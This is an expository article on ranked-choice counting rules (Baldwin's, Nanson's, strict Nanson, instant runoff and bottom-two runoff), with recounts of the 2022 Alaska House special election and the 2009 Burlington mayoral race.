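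The ballots come in pairs. One ballot ranks u first, v second and then everyone else. The other ranks everyone else in the opposite order, then u, then v. Together they give u a margin of two over v and leave every other contest tied, so enough pairs can produce any set of even margins. If m is the number of candidates, the margins in the proof give these starting positions: every triple is level with p at the bottom, every item is m points above p, and b is qm points above p. Candidate d is far ahead. Eliminations then move the other candidates relative to p:

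- Removing a triple lowers each of its three items by 2m points. They fall below p and go out in the next three rounds.
- Removing an item lowers b by m points, and raises every other triple that contains the item by 2m, so that the count can no longer remove that triple at this stage.

The person breaking the ties therefore picks triples one at a time, never two that overlap. If the chosen triples cover every item, b has lost qm points and is level with p. Removing b then lets p survive to the end, where p ties with d and can win the tie. If some items are still uncovered but every remaining triple overlaps an earlier choice, p alone has the lowest score and is eliminated. So finding a way to elect p means solving the puzzle.

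Ties are easy to handle under Nanson's rule. It eliminates candidates by comparing their Borda scores with the average, so it treats candidates with equal scores alike and needs a tie-break only when all remaining candidates have the same score.

Boehmer and colleagues (*Theory and Decision*, 2026) showed that the problem stays NP-complete under Baldwin's rule even with only eight voters. Instant runoff is much easier when there are few voters. With eight voters, at most eight candidates can have first-place votes, and the rest are eliminated first without changing anyone's total. Under Baldwin's rule, each elimination can change the remaining candidates' Borda scores, however few the voters.

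With few candidates, the problem is manageable for any number of voters. Boehmer and colleagues check the possible sets of eliminated candidates, from smallest to largest. A set is reachable if it consists of a smaller reachable set plus one candidate who could be eliminated next. Since m candidates form 2^m sets, there are at most 64 sets to check for the six Council candidates of 1925 and 512 for the nine Standing Committee candidates, but more than a million for twenty candidates. The difficulty therefore matters less for a typical single-seat election than for tasks such as ranking university applicants, where a few assessors may have to rank hundreds of people.

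## Other Borda cut-offs and candidates tied in pairwise contests

Baldwin's method cuts at the lowest Borda score and Nanson's at the average, but many other cut-offs are possible. In August 2026, Goto and Nakada worked out which cut-offs always elect a Condorcet winner. Their paper, *Recursive Borda Aggregation*, replaces an earlier version titled *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers*.

The cut-off also affects candidates who tie some of their head-to-head contests. Such a candidate may be unbeaten without being a Condorcet winner, so the usual majority criteria do not guarantee that they win. Nor do those criteria prevent a win by a candidate who beats nobody but, because of ties, is not a Condorcet loser.

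### Recursive Borda rules

Goto and Nakada call an elimination rule a recursive Borda rule if its removals in each round meet four conditions:

- Neutrality: renaming the candidates changes the names of those who go out and nothing else.
- Borda reducibility: two elections with the same centred Borda scores have the same removals in that round.
- Homogeneity: copying every ballot the same number of times does not change the removals.
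- Minimum-score elimination: unless all scores are equal, everyone with the lowest score goes out. Others may go out too, but never the whole field.

If all scores are equal, the count stops and the remaining candidates tie. This follows from the first two conditions. Renaming the candidates leaves equal scores unchanged, so it cannot change which candidates are eliminated. The only group that stays the same under every renaming is the whole field, and eliminating the whole field means the count ends in a tie.

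The conditions make each round's removals depend on that round's scores, but the first-round scores do not determine the winner. The ballots 2 ABC and 1 BCA give A and B four points each and C one point, and so do 1 ACB and 2 BAC. Every recursive Borda rule removes C from both elections. A then beats B 2–1 in the first, and B beats A 2–1 in the second. When C is removed, each remaining candidate loses one point for every ballot that ranked it above C, so B loses three points and A loses two in the first election, and the reverse happens in the second.

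### How many candidates a rule may remove

A recursive Borda rule is Condorcet-consistent exactly when it never removes a candidate whose score is above the average. Such a rule never removes a Condorcet winner, because a Condorcet winner scores above the average in every round. The new part of the theorem is the converse, that a rule which can remove an above-average candidate is not Condorcet-consistent.

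The 14-voter example, with centred scores of +6 for A, −2 for B and −4 for C, shows why. B beats A 8–6 in that election, so A is not a Condorcet winner. But four voters who cast 1 ABC, 2 ACB and 1 BAC produce the same centred scores, and A is the Condorcet winner there, beating B 3–1 and C 4–0. Borda reducibility requires the first round to remove the same candidates in both elections, so a rule that removed A in the 14-voter election would also remove the Condorcet winner in the four-voter election.

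The same construction works for any candidate X with a positive centred score:

1. Divide X's score into positive margins, one over each rival.
2. Work out the total r(Y) that each rival Y must collect from contests with the other rivals to reach its own score. These totals add up to zero.
3. Give Y a margin of (r(Y) − r(Z))/q over each other rival Z, where q is the number of rivals. Y's margins then add up to r(Y).
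4. Multiply all the margins by a number that makes them even. Pairs of ballots can produce any set of even margins, and homogeneity ensures that the multiplication does not affect the removals.

X is a Condorcet winner in the new election, so a Condorcet-consistent rule must keep X there, and therefore in the original election too.

Among Condorcet-consistent recursive Borda rules, Baldwin's thus removes the fewest candidates possible from any given set of remaining candidates, and Nanson's removes the most. Smith's 1973 theorem had already established which score to use, and this theorem establishes how high the cut-off can be.

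Because of this limit, Nanson's two-group theorem also holds for the whole class, since its proof relies only on candidates above the average surviving. Every Condorcet-consistent recursive Borda rule therefore elects a member of the Smith set and never elects a Condorcet loser.

Some rules within these limits are strange. One of Goto and Nakada's examples makes Baldwin's cut when the number of remaining candidates is odd and removes everyone strictly below the average when it is even. Goto and Nakada exclude such mixtures by adding a uniformity condition. The lowest scorers are always eliminated, but whether anyone else is eliminated must depend only on whether their score is above, at or below the average, with the same cut-off in every election. Only Baldwin's rule, Nanson's rule and the strict Nanson rule remain.

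### The strict Nanson rule

The strict Nanson rule removes everyone whose Borda score is strictly below the average, and stops when all the remaining scores are equal. Marquette's count worked this way, as does *RuleNanson* in the voting software SVVAMP, which then elects the remaining candidate with the lowest index number. The SVVAMP documentation wrongly states that equal scores mean every remaining pairwise contest is a tie. The ballots ABC, BCA and CAB give equal scores, but every contest ends 2–1.

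Whether a rule eliminates candidates below the average Borda score or all those not above it can decide an election, even when no pairwise contest is tied. Suppose eight voters cast 3 ACB, 3 BAC and 2 CBA. B beats A 5–3, C beats B 5–3 and A beats C 6–2. The Borda scores are 9 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C, so B is exactly at the average. The first rule eliminates only C, and B then beats A, while the second eliminates both B and C, so A wins.

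| | Removed in the first round | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Nanson's rule | B and C | A |
| Strict Nanson rule | C | B, who beats A 5–3 |
| Baldwin's rule | C | B, who beats A 5–3 |

In the 14-voter example, by contrast, B is below the average, so the strict rule agrees with Nanson's instead of Baldwin's.

Ignoring the weakest majority does not settle the eight-voter election, because A and B each lose one contest by two votes. The maximin rule elects the candidate whose worst defeat is narrowest. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* (2024) treats Nanson's rule as a refinement of maximin for three candidates, meaning that Nanson's rule always chooses from maximin's winners. Here maximin leaves A and B tied, and Nanson's rule chooses A.

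### Conditions that single out each rule

The definition of a recursive Borda rule takes Borda scores for granted. Goto and Nakada also derive them from conditions that do not mention scores. They consider rules that rank the candidates, with ties allowed, and call the group in last place the bottom tier. Besides neutrality, they impose four conditions:

- Weak faithfulness: if there is only one voter, that voter's first choice is not in the bottom tier.
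- Cancellation: if every head-to-head contest is tied, all the candidates tie.
- Bottom independence: the candidates above the bottom tier finish in the order they would have had if only they had stood.
- Bottom consistency: when two electorates merge, any candidate in both bottom tiers is also in the merged one. If the two bottom tiers are identical, the merged one is the same. An electorate in which everyone ties has no effect on the other's bottom tier.

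The rules that meet all five conditions are recursive Borda rules that remove every candidate with a score up to some cut-off no higher than the average. They are therefore all Condorcet-consistent. Without weak faithfulness, a rule that repeatedly removed the candidates with the highest Borda score would also qualify.

These conditions lead to Borda scores because they make majority cycles cancel out within a round. Suppose the only contests that are not tied are A's win over B, B's win over C and C's win over A, and that these three margins are equal. By neutrality, the bottom tier contains all three candidates or none. Exchanging the names A and B reverses the cycle, so the reversed cycle has the same bottom tier. If the two electorates merge, every contest is tied, and by cancellation everyone ties. But if the shared bottom tier had left anyone out, bottom consistency would have required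 the merged electorate to leave them out too. The cycle alone must therefore produce a complete tie, and adding it to another electorate does not change that electorate's bottom tier.

Any margins that give every candidate a centred score of zero are a combination of such cycles. Two elections with equal Borda scores differ only by such margins, so they have the same bottom tier. A cycle can still affect later rounds once one of its members is eliminated, so no recursive Borda rule meets the full reinforcement condition for complete rankings.

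Further conditions then separate the three rules:

| Rule | Distinctive condition |
|---|---|
| Baldwin's rule | If two electorates' bottom tiers overlap, the merged bottom tier is exactly the overlap. |
| Strict Nanson rule | A candidate above the bottom tier in both electorates stays above it when they merge, unless everyone ties. A candidate who ties with every rival is above the bottom tier, unless everyone ties. |
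| Nanson's rule | A candidate who ties with every rival is in the bottom tier. |

An election with two ballots, ABC and BCA, illustrates the conditions on tied candidates. A ties with both rivals, and B beats C 2–0. The Borda scores of A, B and C are 2, 3 and 1, so A's score equals the average. Nanson's rule removes A and C and elects B. The strict rule removes only C and leaves A and B tied, as Baldwin's rule does.

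These conditions apply to many more elections than those in which a candidate ties every contest. A candidate who ties every contest gets exactly the average score. Since only scores matter within a round, a rule must treat everyone at the average as it would treat that candidate.

Baldwin's rule can remove a candidate who would survive the first round in each of two separate electorates. Suppose one district casts 1 ACB, 1 CAB and 2 CBA, and another casts 1 ABC, 1 BAC and 2 BCA:

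| Borda score | A | B | C | Removed by Baldwin's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First district | 3 | 2 | 7 | B |
| Second district | 3 | 7 | 2 | C |
| Both together | 6 | 9 | 9 | A |

A is second from bottom in each district, with a different candidate below it each time. The strict Nanson rule cannot eliminate a candidate in the combined count if its score is at or above the average in both districts, because its combined score is then at or above the combined average.

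Both Nanson rules fail Baldwin's overlap condition instead. Suppose the centred scores of A, B and C are −6, −2 and +8 in one electorate and +2, −4 and +2 in another. Both rules remove A and B in the first electorate and only B in the second, so the overlap is B. When the electorates are merged, the scores are −4, −6 and +10, and both rules remove A as well as B.

Goto and Nakada argue that this result is not a failure of consistency. The two electorates agree about B but disagree about A, and the overlap condition always keeps a candidate they disagree about. In their view, a principle about merging electorates should preserve agreement, and a separate condition should determine how many candidates to remove. Lederer had already questioned the overlap condition, which Freeman and colleagues had used. That objection affects only one of the new results, the characterisation of Baldwin's rule,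 because the others do not require the condition.

### Deriving Condorcet consistency instead of assuming it

Freeman and colleagues assumed Condorcet consistency when they characterized Baldwin's rule in 2014. Goto and Nakada replace that assumption with cancellation and weak faithfulness, and Condorcet consistency follows.

Cancellation by itself rules out instant runoff. If six voters cast 2 ABC, 2 CBA, 1 BAC and 1 CAB, every ballot has an opposite, so every pairwise contest is tied 3–3 and cancellation requires a three-way tie. But A has two first places, B one and C three, so instant runoff removes B. Anyone who thinks first places should count for something beyond head-to-head results has a reason to reject cancellation. Cancellation does not imply Condorcet consistency, however, since the one-round Borda count satisfies it but can reject a Condorcet winner.

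The two papers also define Baldwin's rule slightly differently, since Freeman and colleagues use parallel-universes tie-breaking and Goto and Nakada do not. Nanson's rule is outside the class that Freeman and colleagues studied because it can remove several candidates with unequal scores at once. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice* characterised Nanson's rule for exactly three candidates, using a stronger form of Condorcet consistency. Goto and Nakada's result covers any number of candidates and does not assume Condorcet consistency in any form.

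In a shorter companion note, Goto and Nakada prove the result for Baldwin's rule by rearranging ballots instead of using linear algebra. This proof is simpler but requires stronger assumptions. When there is only one voter, the outcome must match that voter's whole ranking, and all candidates must tie whenever their Borda scores are equal, even if some of their pairwise contests are not tied.

### Unbeaten candidates and intermediate winners

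If every voter ranks all the candidates, a head-to-head contest can be tied only when the number of voters is even. Ties matter mainly in committees and other small electorates.

A weak Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats or ties with every rival, and a weak Condorcet loser is one who loses to or ties with every rival. In *Weak Condorcet winner(s) revisited*, Felsenthal and Tideman (2014) use "weak Condorcet winner" only for candidates who are not full Condorcet winners. They wrote the paper to clear up confusion over which Condorcet-consistent rules also elect weak Condorcet winners.

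One candidate can be both a weak Condorcet winner and a weak Condorcet loser. *Intermediate Condorcet Winners and Losers* (Barberà and Bossert, 2023) gives an example with the ballots 2 ABCD, 1 ACDB, 1 CDBA and 2 DBCA. A ties 3–3 with every other candidate, while B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, each 4–2. A is therefore the only weak Condorcet winner and the only weak Condorcet loser. A rule that had to elect a weak winner and avoid weak losers would have nobody to elect here. The centred Borda scores are all zero, so every recursive Borda rule declares a four-way tie.

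Barberà and Bossert therefore require at least one decisive result. An intermediate Condorcet winner beats at least one rival and loses to none, while an intermediate Condorcet loser loses to at least one rival and beats none, so no candidate can be both.

An intermediate winner exists unless every contest is tied or the majorities contain a cycle. If some contest is not tied, a search can start with its winner and repeatedly move to a candidate who beats the current one. Because there are finitely many candidates, the search either stops at an unbeaten candidate, who beats at least one other, or returns to an earlier candidate, which completes a cycle.

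An election can have several intermediate winners, and adding a candidate whom every voter ranks last can create one. Suppose two voters cast the ballots ACBD and BACD. A ties with B and beats C and D, while B ties with A and C and beats only D, whom both voters rank last. A and B are both intermediate winners, but without D, B would tie with everyone and lose that status. Barberà and Bossert's stricter version keeps only the intermediate winners with the most head-to-head wins, which in this example is A alone, with or without D.

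### How Nanson's rule can reject an unbeaten candidate

Niou showed in 1987 that Nanson's rule does not always elect a weak Condorcet winner. Four candidates are enough to see how it can drop one. Suppose the margins are as follows:

- W beats Z by 6.
- X and Y each beat Z by 2.
- Y beats W by 2.
- X ties with Y and with W.

X and Y are both unbeaten and both beat Z, so both are intermediate Condorcet winners.

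| Centred score | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | +4 | +2 | +4 | −10 |
| After Z leaves | −2 | 0 | +2 | out |

All three rules remove Z first. X's only win was against Z, so X's score falls to the average. Nanson's rule then removes W and X together and elects Y. The strict Nanson rule and Baldwin's rule remove only W, which leaves X and Y tied at the top.

These two rules never remove an intermediate Condorcet winner. It has no negative margins, so its centred score is never below zero. If the scores differ, the lowest is below zero and so belongs to another candidate. If the scores are all equal, the count stops with the intermediate winner still in it.

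Nanson's choice of Y is easy to defend. Y is also unbeaten and has two wins to X's one, so it is the only intermediate winner under Barberà and Bossert's stricter version. Nanson's rule also avoids a tie that officials might have to break by drawing lots.

That defence fails if the rejected candidate is the only unbeaten one. Suppose W beats Y by 4, Y beats V by 2, V beats W by 2, X ties with all three, and all four beat Z by 4.

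| Centred score | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | +4 | +6 | +4 | +2 | −16 |
| After Z leaves | 0 | +2 | 0 | −2 | out |

Nanson's rule removes V, X and Y together and elects W, although V beat W and no candidate beat X. The other two rules remove Y and then W, leaving V and X tied.

Even that tie violates Barberà and Bossert's consistency condition, which requires a rule to choose only from the intermediate winners if there are any. V lost to Y, so V is not an intermediate winner. Baldwin's rule and the strict Nanson rule guarantee an intermediate winner at least a tie for first place, but the tie can include candidates who have lost a pairwise contest. If officials then draw lots, V could take the seat.

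*When ties are possible* proves that both Nanson's and Baldwin's rules always elect a weak Condorcet winner, meaning an unbeaten candidate, in three-candidate elections that have one. The example of two voters with ballots ABC and BCA is consistent with this result, because Nanson's rule rejects the unbeaten A but elects B, who is also unbeaten.

### How Baldwin's rule can keep a candidate who beats nobody

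An intermediate Condorcet loser has at least one negative margin and no positive ones, so its first-round score is below the average. Both Nanson rules therefore remove it in the first round. Baldwin's rule removes only the candidate with the lowest score, which may be a different candidate.

Suppose Z beats X by 2, Y and W each beat Z by 10, and all the other contests are tied. X beats nobody and loses to Z, so X is an intermediate loser.

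| Centred score | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | +10 | −2 | +10 | −18 |
| Baldwin's rule, after Z leaves | 0 | 0 | 0 | out |
| Both Nanson rules, after X and Z leave | 0 | out | 0 | out |

Z, the only candidate who beat X, has the lowest score because of its two heavy defeats, so Baldwin's rule removes it. W, X and Y are then tied, and the count stops. If officials draw lots among them, X has a one-in-three chance of winning the seat. The Nanson rules leave only W and Y in the tie.

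Baldwin's rule cannot elect an intermediate loser outright; at best, such a candidate ties for the win. Its centred score is never positive, and the centred scores of all candidates add up to zero, so the others cannot all score lower.

The strict Nanson rule is often just a misreading of Nanson's instructions, but in elections with tied contests it is the only one of the three rules that both keeps every intermediate winner to the end and removes every intermediate loser in the first round.

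## The August 2022 Alaska election under different counting rules

On 16 August 2022 Alaska held a special election for its only US House seat, left vacant by the death of Don Young. The candidates were Mary Peltola, a Democrat, and two Republicans, former governor Sarah Palin and Nick Begich III. Peltola won the election, which was the state's first by instant runoff. According to *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification for Ranked Choice Voting Polls* (2026), about 190,000 people voted, and no Democrat had won a statewide race in Alaska for nearly fifteen years.

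The state later published the cast vote record, which lists the rankings on every ballot, so anyone can recount the election under another rule. Such recounts assume that the same candidates would have run and that voters would have ranked them the same way under that rule.

### The ballots and the three head-to-head contests

*A Mathematical Analysis of the 2022 Alaska Special Election for US House* (Graham-Squire and McCune, 2022) sorts the ballots into nine types, leaving out write-in candidates. *Ranked Choice Voting And Condorcet Failure in the Alaska 2022 Special Election* (Clelland, 2023) independently arrives at the same numbers.

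| First choice | Begich second | Palin second | Peltola second | No second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich | – | 27,053 | 15,467 | 11,290 | 53,810 |
| Palin | 34,049 | – | 3,652 | 21,272 | 58,973 |
| Peltola | 47,407 | 4,645 | – | 23,747 | 75,799 |

A ballot that ranks two of the three candidates counts as a complete ranking. Of the 188,582 ballots, 56,309 (30 per cent) name only one candidate and so do not rank the other two against each other.

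| Contest | Winner's votes | Loser's votes | Margin | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begich beats Palin | 101,217 | 63,618 | 37,599 | 23,747 |
| Begich beats Peltola | 87,859 | 79,451 | 8,408 | 21,272 |
| Peltola beats Palin | 91,266 | 86,026 | 5,240 | 11,290 |

Begich is the Condorcet winner and Palin the Condorcet loser. In two of the head-to-head contests, the ballots with no preference between the two candidates outnumber the winning margin, so those voters could in principle have reversed the result. About 70 per cent of the 21,272 people who voted only for Palin would have had to prefer Peltola to reverse Begich's win over Peltola, but 90 per cent of Palin's supporters who named a second choice chose Begich. Peltola's win over Palin is less secure, but it would survive if the 11,290 people who voted only for Begich had split like his other supporters, 64 per cent of whom ranked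 Palin second.

### Recounting the ballots by six rules

Begich had the fewest first-place votes, so instant runoff eliminated him, and Peltola won. Plurality would also have elected Peltola, but four other rules would have elected Begich. One of them, bottom-two runoff, compares the two candidates with the fewest first-place votes head-to-head in each round and eliminates the loser.

| Rule | First round | Winner |
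|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Peltola leads with 75,799 | Peltola |
| Instant runoff | Begich goes out | Peltola, 91,266–86,026 over Palin |
| Bottom-two runoff | Begich beats Palin, who goes out | Begich, 87,859–79,451 over Peltola |
| Coombs's rule | Palin goes out | Begich, 87,859–79,451 over Peltola |
| Baldwin's rule | Palin goes out | Begich, 87,859–79,451 over Peltola |
| Nanson's rule | Palin and Peltola go out | Begich |

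Baldwin's and Nanson's rules need an instruction for ballots that name only one candidate. McCune and Wilson describe three possibilities. Each unranked candidate can receive no points, as if ranked last, one point, as if ranked second, or half a point, the average of the two. The half point is Baldwin's half preference, and it is the version in the table above. The Borda scores under the three instructions are:

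| Points for each unranked candidate | Begich | Palin | Peltola | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 189,076 | 149,644 | 170,717 | 169,812 |
| ½ | 211,585½ | 167,162½ | 186,998 | 188,582 |
| 1 | 234,095 | 184,681 | 203,279 | 207,352 |

Palin has the lowest score in every row, so Baldwin's rule always removes her first, and Begich then beats Peltola. Under Nanson's rule, the number of rounds depends on how many points unranked candidates receive. If they receive none, Peltola scores just above the average and survives the first round but loses to Begich in the second. If each receives more than about 0.18 of a point, Peltola falls below the average and is eliminated in the first round.

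Nanson's own instruction is to give a candidate one point instead of two when a ballot names no one else. Under this rule, Begich has 177,786 points, Peltola 146,970 and Palin 128,372. The average is 151,043, and only Begich is above it, so he wins in one round.

Coombs's rule comes closest to a different result. If a ballot's two unranked candidates each get half a last place, Palin has 80,392½ last places, Peltola 77,383 and Begich 30,806½. Counting only the last places that voters expressed narrows the gap to 62,874 for Palin and 61,102 for Peltola, but Palin is still eliminated first.

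### Adding pairwise checks to instant runoff

Bottom-two runoff counts first places as instant runoff does and changes only how a candidate is eliminated at the end of each round. A candidate can be eliminated only by losing a head-to-head contest, so a Condorcet winner is never eliminated. A Condorcet loser cannot win because it would lose the last head-to-head contest. The rule always elects a member of the Smith set, because a member can lose only to another member, so the last one remaining cannot lose.

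Two other rules check the pairwise results before each elimination:

- Benham's rule elects any remaining candidate who beats all the other remaining candidates head to head. If there is none, it removes the candidate with the fewest first places and checks again.
- Tideman's rule removes everyone outside the Smith set. If several candidates are left, it removes the one with the fewest first places, works out the Smith set of the rest and repeats.

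Benham's and Tideman's rules both elect Begich at the first check. When there is a Condorcet winner, Benham's first check finds that candidate, and Tideman's finds a Smith set containing only that candidate. Tideman's rule removes a Condorcet loser at the start, because the Smith set never includes one. Under Benham's rule, a Condorcet loser can never beat the other remaining candidates, and if it reaches the final two, the other candidate wins.

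These rules can disagree when the majorities form a cycle. In the 14-voter example (6 ACB, 5 BAC, 3 CBA), B and C have the two lowest first-place totals. Bottom-two runoff removes B, who loses to C 9–5, and A then beats C 11–3. Benham's and Tideman's rules remove C, who has the fewest first places, and B then beats A 8–6.

In any three-candidate cycle, bottom-two runoff elects the candidate with the most first places. Each candidate in a cycle beats one rival and loses to the other, so the winner of the first contest then loses to the first-place leader. Benham's and Tideman's rules elect the same candidate as instant runoff in such a cycle.

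*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) describes cycles in two real elections, one for Minneapolis city council in 2021 and one for Oakland school board in 2022. In Minneapolis, the last three candidates were Yusra Arab with 3,236 first-place votes, Robin Wonsley Worlobah with 2,879 and Cam Gordon with 2,800. Arab beat Gordon by 225 votes, Gordon beat Worlobah by 73, and Worlobah beat Arab by 19 (15 in Todd and Volić's count). In Oakland, Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46. Resnick had the most first-place votes and Manigo the fewest.

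| Rule | Minneapolis, last three candidates | Oakland |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff, Benham's rule, Tideman's rule | Worlobah | Hutchinson |
| Bottom-two runoff | Arab | Resnick |
| Baldwin's rule, with half points | Worlobah | Hutchinson |
| Nanson's rule, with half points | Arab | Hutchinson |

Nanson's and Baldwin's rules thus give different results in the Minneapolis election. The winner under Baldwin's rule also depends on how unranked candidates are scored. McCune and Wilson report that Worlobah has the lowest Borda score if unranked candidates get no points, Gordon if they get half a point, and Arab if they get a full point. Baldwin's rule therefore elects Arab in the first case, Worlobah in the second and Gordon in the third.

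### Total Vote Runoff

The Alaska result led the election lawyer Edward Foley and the economist Eric Maskin to propose Baldwin's rule under a new name, "total vote runoff". They presented it in a *Washington Post* column as a small change to Alaska's count. Foley (2023) developed the idea in *Total Vote Runoff* and traces it to correspondence with Maskin. A candidate's "total votes" are their Borda score. The count stops once a candidate has a majority of first places, because continuing it cannot change the winner.

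Foley mainly argues that instant runoff uses only first choices to decide whom to eliminate, whereas his method uses the whole ballot. He writes that his method always elects a candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others, which is true only if there is such a candidate.

Neither author rejects ranked ballots. In *An Improvement to Ranked-Choice Voting*, Maskin told Vermont legislators that instant runoff is a great improvement on plurality. In his example, 40 per cent of voters rank the candidates ABC, 25 per cent BCA and 35 per cent CBA. Plurality elects A, whom 60 per cent of voters rank last. Instant runoff elects C instead, but only after eliminating B, who would beat C 65–35 head-to-head.

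*Condorcet Voting* (Foley and Maskin, 2025) argues more broadly for electing Condorcet winners. If voters and candidates line up from left to right, the Condorcet winner is the median voter's favourite, so electing that candidate favours compromise over the candidates at either end. The Alaska ballots fit this pattern well, with Begich between Peltola and Palin, because only 4.4 per cent of voters ranked Begich last.

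By then Foley and Maskin treated Baldwin's rule as one of several ways to settle a cycle. They thought that because cycles are so rare, the choice mattered little except for resisting strategic voting.

### Replies from supporters of instant runoff

In *A Majority Rule Philosophy for Instant Runoff Voting*, Hyman, Otis and colleagues (2023) defend Peltola's win using a different idea of majority rule. A Condorcet method uses every ballot to compare each pair of candidates. Instant runoff, on their account, leaves out the voters who prefer another major candidate to both. In Alaska, this excludes Peltola's supporters from the comparison between the two Republicans, and Palin beats Begich 58,973–53,810.

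Letting the voters who wanted a Republican decide which Republican should face Peltola makes some sense, but it disregards Peltola voters' clear preference about who should represent them if she lost. Of their ballots, 47,407 ranked Begich above Palin and 4,645 ranked Palin above Begich. The argument also relies on instant runoff's order of finish to decide which candidates count as major, so it explains the method's result better than it justifies it.

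Instant-runoff also worked against Palin's supporters. Clelland points out that some had heard they could safely rank her first because their second choice would count if she was eliminated. She reached the final round, so the second choices of the 34,049 Palin voters who ranked Begich second never helped him against Peltola.

Another reply is that voters might not accept a win by the Condorcet winner. With three candidates, instant runoff fails to elect a Condorcet winner only when that candidate has the fewest first choices, so correcting the result always means electing the candidate who came last on first choices. McCune and Wilson doubt that voters would often tolerate this. Graham-Squire and McCune likewise expect that Peltola's supporters would have protested if Begich had won, because she led on first choices.

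The claim that Condorcet methods would reduce polarisation has also met with criticism. An earlier study by Atkinson, Foley and Ganz used American survey data to compare how well instant-runoff and Condorcet methods promote moderate candidates, assuming that voters know exactly where every candidate stands and rank all of them. McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) relaxed these assumptions in *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* and found that most of the difference between the methods disappeared.

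A designer who wants to keep instant runoff's resistance to tactical voting can add a pairwise check instead of switching to Borda scores. In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules*, Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman (2015) simulated three-candidate elections under 54 rules. Apart from dictatorial rules, the two that voters could manipulate least often were instant runoff and a version of it that elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. With three candidates and no ties, that version is the same as Benham's and Tideman's rules.

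### Other anomalies in the Alaska ballots

Palin was a spoiler, a losing candidate whose presence changed the winner. If she had withdrawn and the ballots had otherwise stayed the same, Begich would have beaten Peltola.

Peltola would also have lost if she had won more first-choice support from certain voters. Graham-Squire and McCune suppose that 6,000 people who voted only for Palin had instead ranked Peltola first and Palin second:

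| | Actual ballots | After 6,000 voters switch to Peltola |
|---|---|---|
| First places: Begich | 53,810 | 53,810 |
| First places: Palin | 58,973 | 52,973 |
| First places: Peltola | 75,799 | 81,799 |
| Eliminated first | Begich | Palin |
| Final contest | Peltola beats Palin 91,266–86,026 | Begich beats Peltola 87,859–85,451 |

This is a failure of monotonicity. The extra votes help Peltola directly, but they also mean that she faces Begich in the final round instead of Palin, and she can beat only Palin. Any number of such voters from 5,164 to 8,407 has this effect. With fewer, Palin has at least as many first places as Begich, and with more, Peltola catches up with Begich in the final round.

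The same ballots also show a failure of participation, known as a no-show paradox. If 6,000 of the voters who ranked Palin first, Begich second and Peltola last had not voted, Palin would have been eliminated first. Begich would then have beaten Peltola 81,859–79,451, and those voters preferred Begich to Peltola, the actual winner. Any number of these abstentions from 5,164 to 8,407 would have had this effect. The range is the same as before because each abstention removes one vote from Palin in the first round and one from Begich in the final.

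Exhausted ballots also meant that Peltola won with only 48.4 per cent of all ballots. Clelland notes that no voting system can guarantee a majority of all votes cast when there are more than two candidates.

Graham-Squire and McCune knew of only two earlier monotonicity failures among hundreds of American instant-runoff elections, and no earlier no-show paradox. They attribute the cluster of anomalies to a close contest and an unusual field, in which two Republicans split their party's vote and one of them was widely disliked. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (2023) cites a later survey of American elections that went beyond the first round. The survey found that the winner could have lost by gaining support in 2.2 per cent of these elections, a loser could have won by losing support in 1.6 per cent, and 0.5 per cent had a no-show paradox.

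### Burlington, Vermont, 2009

The earlier American election in which instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner was the Burlington mayoral race of 3 March 2009. Kurt Wright, a Republican, led the five candidates on first choices, but the incumbent, Bob Kiss of the Progressive Party, won the instant runoff. The Condorcet winner was Andy Montroll, a Democrat.

When three candidates were left, Wright had 3,297 first-place votes, Kiss 2,982 and Montroll 2,554. Montroll was eliminated, and Kiss beat Wright 4,314–4,064. But Montroll would have beaten Kiss 4,067–3,477 and Wright 4,597–3,668, so bottom-two runoff, Baldwin's rule and Nanson's rule all elect him from these three. Plurality elects Wright and instant runoff elects Kiss, whereas in Alaska the two rules elect the same candidate. Neither rule elects Montroll, the Condorcet winner.

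Burlington also had a monotonicity failure. Of Wright's supporters, 495 ranked Kiss second and 1,289 ranked nobody else. If all 495 and 305 of the 1,289 had moved Kiss to first place, Wright would have dropped to 2,497 first-place votes and been eliminated. Montroll would then have beaten Kiss 4,067 to 3,782.

The no-show paradox seen in Alaska did not occur in Burlington's 2009 mayoral election. Voters who ranked Wright first, Montroll second and Kiss third could not have elected Montroll by staying home. At least 744 of them would have had to abstain for Wright to be eliminated before Montroll. Montroll led Kiss by only 590 votes head to head, so without those voters he would have lost the final round to Kiss.

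### How often elections have a Condorcet winner

Todd and Volić looked for Condorcet winners in four large collections of ranked ballots:

| Ballots | Elections | With a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| United States, public elections and a professional society | 538 | 536 (99.6%) |
| Scottish local councils | 1,070 | 1,056 (98.7%) |
| Australian state and mayoral elections | 328 | 328 (100%) |
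| Online polls | 22,309 | 16,425 (73.6%) |

The two American exceptions are Minneapolis and Oakland. Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats at once, so parties often ran more than one candidate. The online polls with a Condorcet winner averaged nine options and only 33 voters. Small electorates produce more tied contests, and a single tie can leave a poll without a Condorcet winner, so these polls are weak evidence about public elections.

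Many elections in such collections are one-sided, and a candidate with a majority of first places wins under both instant runoff and any Condorcet method. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023), by Graham-Squire and McCune, gives a better test because it covers only elections without a first-round majority. Foley and Maskin count 185 of these and report that all but two had a Condorcet winner. If Burlington and Alaska are the only elections among the other 183 in which instant runoff failed to elect the Condorcet winner, its failure rate was about 1.1 per cent.

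McCune and Wilson found two further misses in 2021, in the mayoral election in Hunters Hill, Australia, and a city council election in Moab, Utah. The Moab election filled several seats, so it is not a clear failure of a single-seat count. Hunters Hill may also explain a disagreement between two surveys. Foley and Maskin report one mayoral race without a Condorcet winner among 155 contested elections in New South Wales, while Todd and Volić found a Condorcet winner in every Australian election they examined.

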